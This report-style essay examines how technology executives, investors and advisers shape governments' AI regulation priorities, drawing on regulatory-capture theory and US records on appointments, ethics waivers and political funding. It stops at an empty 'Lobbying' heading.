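# How technology executives and advisers influence governments' priorities in AI regulation

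## Who advises governments on AI, and what counts as influence

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on advice from people who build it, sell it or invest in it, because a handful of companies run the most capable systems and few civil servants have trained one. Executives, investors and researchers sit on advisory councils, testify to legislatures, write voluntary pledges, pay for lobbying and election campaigns, and sometimes take government jobs. Many of them stand to gain or lose from the resulting rules.

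Some critics suspect that companies dwell on catastrophes, such as AI-designed bioweapons, to win rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, or to distract from harm their products already do. Others suspect that companies dwell on innovation and competition with China to stop regulation altogether. Both could be right, since companies disagree with one another and change their positions. Both groups of critics are claiming, in part, that technologists affect which problems governments take up.

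### Five roles

The most direct way to influence policy is to become an official, who can issue orders, spend money or hire. Scott Kupor, a former managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz who now heads the US government's personnel office, is one of four officials leading the White House's AI task force, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Outside advisers make recommendations and leave the decisions to others. The investor David Sacks co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (Revolving Door Project, 2026), a hostile profile from an advocacy group.

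Witnesses testify to legislators, usually in public, as Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has done in the US Senate. Drafters write the commitments that companies make to governments. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) names the company Anthropic as one of six firms that signed the White House accord of September 2026, though it is not clear from the signatures who wrote the text. Funders pay for lobbyists, research and campaigns. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has given money to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates).

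One person can hold several of these roles, in turn or at once, and some roles are much better documented than others. A hearing produces a transcript, and a campaign donation usually produces a filing with a date and an amount, but a private conversation between an adviser and a president may leave no record. The best-documented role is therefore not necessarily the most powerful.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, list 15 mechanisms of industry influence, and people in most of the roles can use several of them. Advocacy, as they define it, includes private meetings and court filings as well as testimony. Funders can influence policy indirectly by supporting academics whose research policymakers later read. Some mechanisms don't require any of these roles. Regulators may favour people they see as high in status or who move in the same social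 circles, and nobody files disclosures about this kind of influence.

### Four groups of priorities

Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm from advanced AI, such as mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control. New York's new safety law addresses this risk by requiring AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to register with the state, publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, according to AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026).

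Fairness concerns are about discrimination and unequal treatment, for example in hiring, credit, housing or policing. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how the tool treats candidates of different sexes and races.

Open-weight models have trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download, run and modify. The European Union's AI Act benefits their developers by exempting free and open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless a model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

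Deployment harms come from AI products in ordinary use, such as privacy loss, fraud, unsafe companion chatbots, job loss, and sexual deepfakes. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires online platforms to remove sexual images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted.

The open-weight group concerns a way of releasing models, which some people want to protect and others want to restrict, whereas the other three groups are kinds of harm. Unlike fraud, open weights are therefore something a company can support.

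Some rules serve several groups. The White House task force is to review how companies report data leaks, hacking and other security incidents, according to *美国国家情报总监出任白宫AI事务主管* (2026), an article from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. A data leak is a deployment harm and a large enough hack is a catastrophe, so one reporting rule that covers both serves two priorities. A government could serve a third by adding discriminatory decisions to the list of reportable events. But much depends on which companies the rule covers. New York's revenue threshold, for example, leaves out a small company even if its companion chatbot is dangerous.

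Other rules advance some priorities at the expense of others. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it cannot recall them, and users can strip out the safeguards. People worried about catastrophic risk therefore sometimes want limits on release, which reduce openness. Such limits also deny outside researchers a chance to examine the model for bias, but they keep a tool that no company monitors away from people who make sexual deepfakes. A technologist who persuades a government to restrict open weights, or to leave them alone, affects all four priorities.

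### Access, influence and capture

On 4 September 2025 President Trump hosted a dinner for technology executives, and the White House published their remarks the next day in *President Trump, Tech Leaders Unite to Power American AI Dominance* (2025). The guests had access, meaning a chance to put their case to someone with power, but a guest list is not evidence that anyone changed a decision.

Influence means that a decision came out differently because of what someone said or did. For example, people familiar with the matter told Semafor that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks had persuaded the White House to postpone an order on AI oversight. Influence can be harmless or good. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable because regulators need the expertise. If a company persuades a government to adopt a rule that benefits the public, that is not regulatory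 capture.

Agenda-setting is influence over which problems policymakers discuss, and it operates before any rule exists. Wei and colleagues include in it playing particular data up or down, setting priorities in a policy conversation, and framing a problem in a way that favours industry. For example, a committee might spend its only hearing of the year on whether a chatbot could help someone make a pathogen. It may reach a sound conclusion, but it will not have asked whether landlords' screening software turns away Black tenants, and no one will have needed to oppose discussing that.

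Regulatory capture is the narrower case in which regulation is steered towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public interest. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, add that the steering must be consistent or repeated and must happen "by the intent and action of the industry itself". An industry that merely benefits from a rule has not captured the regulator, since a rule written for the public can also benefit companies.

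In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 version of the theory, established companies acquire regulation to keep newcomers out. Most commentators on AI use "capture" in this sense, as Wei and colleagues observe. Carpenter and Moss also describe "corrosive capture", in which companies get rules weakened or get regulators not to enforce them. The suspicions about catastrophe and about innovation are therefore both allegations of capture, and they need the same proof. Wei and colleagues add that captured rules may strike a poor balance between worthy public goals, such as safety and justice, a possibility that closely fits the dispute over priorities.

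Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when special interests reduce the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off than with none. They call it strong when the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced it entirely. Evidence of capture in an AI law is therefore not enough to show that the government should repeal it.

### What would prove capture

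In *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014), a chapter of the same book, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter warned that although generations of researchers have shown that laws or agency decisions correlate with what an industry wanted, few have shown that the correlation amounts to capture. The government may have been representing people who happened to agree with the industry. It may have had good reason to give weight to some feature of the companies. Or the public interest and the industry's interest may have coincided on that point. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* that an AI rule matching one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture.

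Carpenter and Moss discuss the example of large textile companies that stopped asking for changes to US limits on cotton dust once they had complied with them. The economist W. Kip Viscusi inferred that the companies liked the limits because the cost of compliance kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that he may be right, but that inertia, the general difficulty of changing American law, or broad public support would also explain why the limits lasted. Similarly, when a leading AI developer backs a law requiring safety frameworks it already publishes, its support is consistent with the law shutting out competitors, but also with the law being a sensible rule that costs the developer little to accept.

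Even a frank statement of motive does not prove influence. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, because the commission could be made useful to the railroads. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it records the prediction of one man with a stake in the outcome, and does not show whether the commission went on to favour the railroads.

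They ask anyone alleging capture for three things: a model of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong, a policy shift away from it and towards the industry, and industry action and intent that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. For advice on AI it helps to split action from intent, which makes four pieces of evidence:

- a preference that the company or adviser is known to have held before the decision;
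- a channel through which the preference reached the people deciding;
- a change in the outcome;
- a loss to the public interest.

Suppose a draft bill places safety duties on any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the final law raises this compute threshold tenfold, so that it covers only the largest models. To show that a company influenced the change, a researcher would look for a letter or speech in which the company asked for the higher figure before the change was made, since companies often praise whatever they got afterwards. The researcher would also look for a record of a meeting with the bill's sponsors, or of an adviser who carried the request, and would need some reason to think that the sponsors would otherwise have kept the lower figure. Showing that the influence made the law worse would also require an argument that the models between the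 two thresholds pose risks serious enough to justify the cost of regulating them.

The requirement of intent is hard to apply to AI. Carpenter and Moss require that the industry "actively and knowingly" push regulation away from the public interest. An executive who sincerely believes that AI could kill millions, and who persuades a government to concentrate on that risk, does not meet this requirement, even if the executive is mistaken and the company profits. A documented earlier preference is only a proxy for intent, because it shows what someone wanted but not why.

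The public interest is no easier to define. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests judging it by the intent of the statutes a legislature has passed, which a researcher can compare with what the regulator does. This works for an agency with a clear mandate. It helps much less where legislatures have passed few statutes on AI, and least of all with agenda-setting, which can prevent a statute from being passed. The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the Carpenter and Moss definition exceptionally demanding, and the criticism has some merit. Carpenter and Moss's best candidate for a full proof of capture is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the US airline business until it was abolished. They consider even that case open to question.

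### Neglect

People who complain about influence are often complaining that governments neglect something. A government neglects an issue when it gives the issue less policy attention than a stated standard calls for, so the choice of standard can change whether the issue counts as neglected.

The simplest measure is absolute attention, which is the number of hearings, bills or enforcement actions on a subject. A low count is informative, but a rising one can mislead. If a legislature devotes 4 of its 10 AI hearings to discrimination in one year and 8 of 40 the next, the number of hearings on discrimination has doubled but their share has halved. The smaller share doesn't show that the other hearings displaced hearings on discrimination (crowding out), because without them the legislature might have held no more than 4 on that subject.

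A researcher can also compare attention with public concern. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll published in September 2026 and reported by Xinhua, three quarters of Americans worried that AI companies were doing far too little to prevent serious harm to society. This strongly suggests that Americans want some kind of action, but it gives little indication of their priorities, since a respondent could have had bioweapons, job losses or deepfakes in mind.

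The remaining yardstick is recorded harm, which suits some concerns far better than others. Victims of sexual deepfakes can report them, but an applicant rejected by a biased program may never learn that a program was involved. *Brainrot* (2026) treats deskilling (the loss of abilities that people hand over to AI) and addiction as overlooked risks. Both build up slowly and may never produce an incident to report. Recorded harm suits catastrophic risk least, because that risk lies mostly in the future. Judged by past damage, almost any attention to it looks excessive, so people who defend that attention have to rely on forecasts.

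### Which evidence answers which question

Theories of expertise and regulation explain how advice could shift governments' priorities, but they don't show that it did. Public records establish who held a post, who paid and who had a financial interest. Interviews and news reports describe channels that leave no official record, but only as insiders and journalists perceive them. Transcripts and consultation files show who raised which concern. Case histories that follow a rule from draft to final text come closest to showing that advice changed the outcome. Experiments and surveys can test whether attention to catastrophe reduces concern about other harms, at least among participants. Counts of laws show which issues ended up receiving policy attention.

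## Theories of how industry expertise shapes regulatory priorities

### Regulation as something an industry buys

Governments have the power to coerce, which no company shares. In *The theory of economic regulation*, the 1971 article that most later discussion of regulatory capture draws on, Stigler asked what an industry would want from that power. He listed cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products, and price-fixing. He expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over entry, because new firms would soon arrive to share a cash subsidy. He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

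In Chicago Booth Review (1993), the economist Sam Peltzman sets out Stigler's explanation of why a democracy would protect companies at the expense of consumers, who outnumber them. In this account, a protective rule takes a little from each consumer, so few consumers think it worth the effort to learn about it. The rule gives a lot to each company, and a few companies can organise more easily than millions of customers. The companies offer politicians votes, campaign money and later jobs, and the politicians supply the rule.

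If Stigler's theory is right, governments will mostly attend to AI problems that an organised group wants addressed. Job applicants rejected by a biased program are scattered, and the victims of a future catastrophe can't organise at all. If a government addresses either problem anyway, a follower of Stigler would look for a company that benefits.

In 1976 Peltzman built a model in which the industry gets only part of what it wants. His regulator seeks as much political support as possible. Consumers withdraw support as the price they pay goes up, while the industry gives more support as its profits grow. The regulator stops raising the price when

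extra support per dollar of profit × extra profit per dollar of price = support lost per dollar of price.

The right-hand side is above zero, so raising the price above the regulated level would still increase the industry's profit. A monopolist would keep raising the price until doing so added no more profit, so the regulated price is below the monopoly price. The same reasoning could apply if "price" is replaced with leniency towards AI companies. A scandal over companion chatbots makes the regulator lose more support by being lenient, so the rules tighten even if companies lobby just as hard as before.

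Organised groups outside the AI industry might also try to steer an AI regulator because AI threatens their interests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists education, healthcare, finance, law and the media among those threatened. Stigler gave a similar example, in which railroads used state regulation against trucks. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

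Stigler also compared truck weight limits across the states and found them stricter where railroads made shorter hauls, the routes on which trucks compete best. This pattern suggests railroad influence, but Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, relay Daniel Carpenter's alternative explanation that states with long hauls may have fewer people, so heavy trucks endanger fewer of them. They add that Stigler's theory fits later events poorly, since the United States deregulated airlines and trucking in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and it also adopted extensive environmental and consumer rules that industry opposed.

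### Information capture

Information capture is influence gained by supplying the technical information on which regulators depend. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner worked out an extreme form of it, in which companies bury a regulator in detail. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes a process that runs roughly as follows:

1. US law obliges an agency to consider every comment on a proposed rule, and puts no limit on how long or technical a comment may be.
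2. Companies with technical and legal staff send letters, data, follow-up memos and petitions throughout the life of the rule.
3. Every addition raises the cost of keeping up, so public interest groups with little money drop out, sometimes midway.
4. The agency faces a lopsided record, and nearly all the credible threats to sue come from industry.

Wagner thinks the pressure probably affects some of the choices officials make, though they may not give in on every point. This can happen even if officials are determined to resist and nobody intends it. Carpenter and Moss define capture as intentional, so an agency could go through the whole process Wagner describes without being captured in their sense.

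Wagner drew her examples from pollution rules, where documents are plentiful. In AI, too little information is as likely to be the problem as too much, since companies hold the usage data and many of the test results. Wagner's theory also covers this case, because she counts secrecy as another way to make information harder for others to obtain and use.

Either version can skew priorities without anyone lying. Suppose a developer publishes a hundred pages on whether its model could help someone make a pathogen, and nothing on how often teenagers talk to the model about self-harm. An official who reads everything on file will learn a good deal about the pathogen risk but will have to guess how common the self-harm conversations are, and may therefore write rules about the pathogen risk.

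### Cultural capture

Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that regulators are more likely to adopt a position when it comes from someone they see as part of their own group, someone of higher status, or someone in their social network. He calls this kind of influence, which doesn't depend on information, cultural capture.

He relies partly on laboratory experiments. In one, researchers labelled some participants "stars", supposedly for their scores on a trivia quiz but in fact more or less at random. Other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Deferring to expertise can be sensible, but a high trivia score doesn't justify offering someone a better deal.

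Kwak's main example is US bank regulation before the 2008 crisis. Regulators and bankers were often at different stages of the same career. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists. In 2010, a team from the new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution. An employee of the institution's regular regulator said "No, I'm one of you" when an executive introduced himself, thinking the employee was one of the visitors.

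With AI, status seems likely to matter most when experts speak about subjects outside their expertise. Someone who has trained a frontier model knows things about training that officials should hear. The same person's views on unemployment, biology or Chinese politics may deserve no more weight than anyone else's, but an impressed official may not make the distinction. Under this theory, officials' priorities would depend on whom they admire. Those who admire researchers worried about AI would drift towards focusing on catastrophic risk, while those who admire investors would drift towards leaving the industry alone.

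Cultural capture is almost impossible to prove, because an official who agrees with a famous researcher may have been dazzled or may have been persuaded by a good argument. When critics asked how anyone could show that it happens, Kwak (2016) replied in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, "I completely concede the identification problem." Kwak argues that governments that guard only against bribery and similar practices will miss other kinds of influence. This is a fair reason for caution, but it is not evidence about any particular AI policy.

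### Warnings of catastrophe as a barrier to entry

The best-known suspicion about AI companies follows Stigler's theory. Leading developers warn that AI could cause a catastrophe, and governments respond by requiring developers to test, document, report or obtain a licence. These requirements cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, and developers of open-weight models may be unable to meet some of them at all, because they can't monitor or recall a model that others have downloaded. Rivals leave the market, and the companies that gave the warnings gain their customers.

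Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. The investor Marc Andreessen had made a similar case that June, using the economist Bruce Yandle's story of Baptists and bootleggers. Both groups supported bans on selling alcohol, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers because the bans were good for business. The accusers had interests too, as Meta was releasing open-weight models and Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups.

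In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) extends the argument to technology law in general. He expects companies such as Google and Facebook to help write the rules meant to constrain them, and he would rather rely on existing law against fraud, negligence and other familiar wrongs.

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, that described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). Sacks also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

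Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). A week later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rebutted the accusations and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Agreeing with the administration has no bearing on whether a company is trying to shut out competitors. Amodei's more relevant point was that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had backed, was written to exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

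### What an exemption does to the argument

Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer, large or small, $5 million a year for testing, paperwork and staff.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Cost with a $500 million exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Medium | $600 million | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| Small | $20 million | 25% | 0% |

If a law costs a large company and a small one $5 million each, a small company that was making a profit of $3 million now loses $2 million and closes. Its customers might then all take their $20 million in spending to the large company. If the large company keeps 30 cents of every extra dollar of sales, it gains $6 million, which leaves it $1 million ahead after the cost of complying, even though only one competitor has closed. In general, a company gains from such a law when the extra profit from the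 customers it picks up exceeds its own cost of complying.

With the exemption, the small company stays open and the large one is $5 million worse off. This removes the motive Sacks described, at least where small companies are concerned. A company that grows past the threshold will face a cost of about 1% of revenue, which is a nuisance but hardly a barrier.

Part of the argument still holds. The medium-sized company still bears a burden about 17 times heavier, relative to its revenue, than the large one. If dozens of states pass different laws, a small company may have to pay lawyers to confirm that it is exempt. A revenue exemption may also do little for open-weight models. If a law requires large developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model, a large company can't comply and also release the weights. Start-ups that would have built products on those weights then can't use them,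 even though the law exempts the start-ups themselves.

An exemption for small AI companies doesn't refute Stigler's theory either. He argued that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, and pointed to the oil import quotas of 1959, which let the smallest refineries import 11.4% of the oil they used and the largest only 3.8%. The AI exemption could likewise reflect small companies' lobbying. But if his theory can also explain a law without the exemption, neither law is much of a test. Anyone using the theory would need to say beforehand which companies are politically strong.

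A company may also want regulation for a reason that harms nobody. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and specialists who adapt it for particular uses. Suitable safety standards for both act as a commitment device, improving safety and performance compared with no regulation. In the same model, weak rules that bind only the specialists can make the technology less safe. So a developer that asks for rules on itself may be seeking a commitment that benefits everyone, and one that wants government to regulate only the uses of AI deserves some suspicion too.

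### Technical safety work in place of law

A different theory holds that companies use safety research to avoid binding rules. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) start from legal scholar Tim Wu's work on file-sharing networks such as Napster, whose developers tried to design the software so that copyright law would be hard to apply. Wu distinguished between avoiding existing law and changing future law. Yew and Judge argue that AI companies can use protective technology to do both.

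One of their examples of avoidance is Meta's default end-to-end encryption on Messenger, which the company presented as a matter of privacy, safety and security. Encryption protects users, but it also prevents Meta from reading their messages, which spares the company the expense of dealing with subpoenas for them.

A company can influence upcoming legislation by developing tests for dangerous capabilities and publishing the results, which makes it an authority on how to measure risk. It can then describe the science as too young for detailed legislation and offer voluntary commitments to act if a test finds something alarming. Officials then focus on improving the tests and postpone binding duties. Yew and Judge quote Anthropic's 2024 response to SB 1047, an earlier California bill, in which Amodei wrote that the "nascency" of evaluation science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively,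 too early". In 2023, OpenAI told the US government to concentrate on maturing "nascent" evaluation practices.

Yew and Judge treat open-source releases in the same way, because a company can use them to seek exemptions from regulation. On this view, open-weight developers, the victims in the barrier-to-entry argument, also have something to gain. Companies can use fairness for the same purpose. Yew and Judge cite the scholar Rodrigo Ochigame, who argued that after the technology scandals of 2018 companies moved the discussion towards voluntary ethical principles and technical fixes for bias, such as "unbiased" facial recognition for the police.

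Yew and Judge were both affiliated with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which works on AI safety, so they don't dismiss the whole subject as a distraction. Nor do they claim that the technologies protect no one. Their examples show that companies made these arguments and had something to gain, but not that a legislature would otherwise have passed a stricter law. Evaluation science may really have been immature in 2024. Voluntary practices also sometimes become compulsory. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which several companies were already doing by choice.

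### Innovation and competition with China

The opposite suspicion is that companies use the fear of losing to China to keep governments from regulating at all. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google described in its submission a "global AI competition" that policy decisions would settle. The same year, Congress considered but did not enact a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which supporters said the United States needed to avoid losing to China.

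The argument that regulation could let China dominate AI makes every rule seem more harmful. An official who accepts it starts to judge a bias audit by that danger rather than by the discrimination the audit might prevent, and almost no audit seems worth the risk. The argument therefore threatens fairness and deployment rules as much as rules about catastrophe. In the barrier-to-entry theory, by contrast, incumbents ask for some regulation.

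Abiri replies that the Regulation Sacrifice rests on three false assumptions. The first is that a lead in AI will last, but the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. The second is that regulation slows companies down substantially, but clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. The third is that moving faster without safeguards makes a country safer on balance, but dangerous capabilities spread to its enemies too.

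These are good objections to the policy, but they are little evidence of who caused it. Politicians have their own reasons to talk about China. Abiri himself attributes the idea's persistence to companies, to politicians who want simple stories, and to a public ready to see competition everywhere. The quotations show that companies and officials were making the same argument in 2025, but not which of them persuaded the other.

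### Replies to the suspicions

Many of the people who warn about catastrophe have no AI product to protect. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers. Yoshua Bengio, a university professor, has given similar warnings. This is strong evidence that companies did not invent the concern, but weaker evidence that they have not exploited it, since the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory holds that self-interested groups benefit most when their allies are sincere. Wei and colleagues note that companies can also fund academics whose views suit them. That possibility also applies to academics who argue for less regulation, such as Dickinson.

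Disagreement between companies makes a single industry plan hard to believe. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* reports that large parts of the technology industry strongly opposed SB 1047, a proposed California law that covered only the most advanced models. This counts against the view that the industry as a whole was using warnings of catastrophe to obtain such a law. It better fits Yew and Judge's account, in which companies welcome discussion of risk until somebody drafts a binding duty. Some companies could still capture a rule against the wishes of others, so a critic who alleges capture has to name the companies that would gain.

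Finally, a speaker's interest in a claim is a good reason to check it with someone who doesn't share that interest, but no reason to assume it is false. A locksmith who warns about burglars profits from the warning but may still be right. Kwak concedes that the banking industry's position was often a plausible reading of the public interest. Shapiro, in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, treats the BP oil spill as a fairly clear case of capture because the companies had considerable influence over regulators, who failed abjectly to protect the public, but cases in AI policy are rarely that clear.

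### What would tell the theories apart

Most of these theories can explain why a company praises or attacks a law after it passes. Their predictions differ more about what companies do while the law is being drafted. An incumbent that wants to shut out rivals can be expected to resist exemptions for small companies, or accept them only under pressure. Records showing that it proposed an exemption before anyone demanded one would greatly weaken the barrier-to-entry theory for that law. The theory would become somewhat more plausible again if small developers then closed or moved away despite the exemption.

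For *Anti-Regulatory AI*, the key evidence is how a company responds when a legislator proposes to make its own voluntary standard compulsory. The added cost should be small because the company already does the work, so opposition would suggest that the standard was partly a way to avoid legislation. But a company could reasonably object to a badly drafted version, so researchers would have to examine the amendments it requested.

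Arguments about competition with China can be tested in a similar way. A company that sincerely fears losing the AI race should support measures that would help win it at the company's own expense, such as limits on selling advanced chips to China or costly security for model weights. It should also not object to rules that barely affect the race, such as a ban on sexual deepfakes. If it cites China in opposing such rules too, it is probably using the race as a pretext.

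Information capture should weaken when officials get another source of facts. If a government laboratory began collecting its own data on chatbot harms and regulators then gave those harms higher priority, that would suggest that their earlier priorities had reflected what companies chose to supply. If priorities did not change, lobbying or advisers' status would be more likely explanations. Researchers could test the effect of status by showing officials the same argument under a famous name and under an unknown one. Officials who were following the evidence would give both versions the same weight.

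## Public records: appointments, ethics waivers, lobbying and election money in the United States

US law requires lobbyists to report what they earn or spend, campaign committees to name their donors, and senior officials to declare their investments. Knowingly falsifying these reports can be a crime, so they are more reliable evidence than rumour or a company's own account. But Congress requires them to give much more detail about the money than about its purpose.

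### Appointments

Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, held the most prominent early post, as chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Congress created the commission in 2018, and Schmidt chaired it until it closed in 2021. Its members included Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business, and Safra Catz of Oracle, whose companies were both selling computing to the government. In its final report the commission warned that the United States was not ready to compete with China in AI and asked Congress to raise civilian spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026.

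CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt had invested in several AI start-ups while he chaired the commission, though it found no sign that he had broken ethics rules. A judge ruled that open-government laws covered the commission's papers and meetings only after the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, sued. Schmidt was not to blame for the focus on defence and China, because Congress had put "national security" in the commission's name before he became chair.

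The second Trump administration brought technology investors and executives into the White House. Michael Kratsios, a former managing director of Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, became director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy in March 2025 after Senate confirmation. In December 2024, Trump picked Sriram Krishnan, until then a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, as senior policy adviser on AI. Scott Kupor, the personnel chief who co-chairs the AI task force, also came from Andreessen Horowitz.

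Kupor told Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, that the worst approach would be to write rules that assume knowledge about AI will not change. He planned to consult the energy, manufacturing, security and financial services industries first. The list omits consumer and civil-rights groups, although the task force may hear from them in other ways. Curi also reports that two officials outside Kupor's camp, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and chief of staff Susie Wiles, have quietly encouraged some oversight. Neither comes from the AI industry.

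Business people also dominate the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Of the council's 13 members, 12 are industry executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments, according to the Revolving Door Project. They include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Larry Ellison of Oracle, Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz, and Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia when he joined, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). President Biden's council had about 30 members, most of them academics.

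Because the council only advises, its makeup matters mainly for which issues get on the agenda. A chip executive will readily think of export rules and electricity supply, but few members are likely to meet, through their work, a tenant rejected by screening software.

### David Sacks and his waivers

David Sacks has the best-documented conflict of interest in AI policy, though important parts of it remain unknown. He became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025 and remained a partner at Craft Ventures, the venture capital firm he co-founded. He could do both because he was a special government employee, a temporary official who may work up to 130 days a year and keep an outside job. A month earlier, he wrote on X that he wanted to spend half his time in Washington and half in Silicon Valley, "staying on the cutting edge".

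Keeping the job at Craft raised a legal problem. Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for executive branch officials, including special government employees, to work on particular matters that affect their own finances. An ethics waiver is written permission to do the work anyway. Before granting one, the appointing official must have a full account of the person's investments and conclude that they are "not so substantial as to be deemed likely to affect the integrity" of the person's work. The conflict of interest remains, but the person is no longer criminally liable for acting despite it, as long as the waiver covers the matters and investments involved.

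The White House gave Sacks two waivers in 2025, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. Senator Elizabeth Warren described the first in a May 2025 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million of crypto assets, including at least $85 million of his own, but he kept stakes in private crypto companies that were hard to sell. The White House acknowledged that his work could change the value of those stakes, but allowed him to keep them because they made up less than 3.8% of his investments. By that reasoning, a richer adviser could keep larger stakes, such as $38 million in a $1 billion portfolio.

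Sacks sold AI-related holdings in Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. He and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). The New York Times counted 449 AI companies among his 708 technology investments (63%).

These counts measure a conflict of interest only roughly, because four hundred tiny stakes may be worth less than one large one, and the value of Sacks's stakes is not public. The companies would also not all benefit from the same policy. A start-up that builds products on other firms' models probably gains from light regulation, but one that sells bias audits could lose most of its customers. The counts do show that Sacks had a broad personal stake in AI policy, and that he could hardly have avoided the conflict by recusing himself from a few decisions.

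Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and "like a presidential pardon in advance". Sacks replied on his podcast that the job had cost him money and that he had given up hundreds of millions of dollars in promising investments. He also said the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments.

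The sales count in his favour, since a man who took the job to enrich himself would have had little reason to sell so much first. Citing the ethics office is a weaker defence, at least for the crypto waiver. The White House wrote that it had consulted the office on that waiver, as the law requires, but that the decision was ultimately its own. Warren could not tell from the document whether the office had supported or opposed the waiver.

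In a September letter from Senator Warren's office (2025), eight members of Congress, five of them senators, asked whether Sacks had exceeded the 130-day limit. He would have reached it on 25 July if he had worked every weekday since the inauguration. Craft said Sacks was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit. The White House said he counted only days he worked as the AI and crypto adviser.

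When the legislators wrote, on the administration's 167th business day, Sacks could have averaged just under four days of government work a week and still been within the 130-day limit. A full year has about 260 weekdays, so splitting them evenly between Washington and California would use the whole allowance. The ethics office counts any day on which an unpaid employee does more than trivial work, so he would have gone over if he had also done such work for the White House on a few of his California days. The legislators did not have a list of the days he worked, which would be needed to determine whether he exceeded the limit.

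Sacks resigned in March 2026 and became co-chair of the science council the same month, according to the Revolving Door Project. He may have kept his influence after leaving office. In October, Curi still named him as a leading representative of the officials and advisers who fear that new rules would slow model development or reduce competition.

### Lobbying

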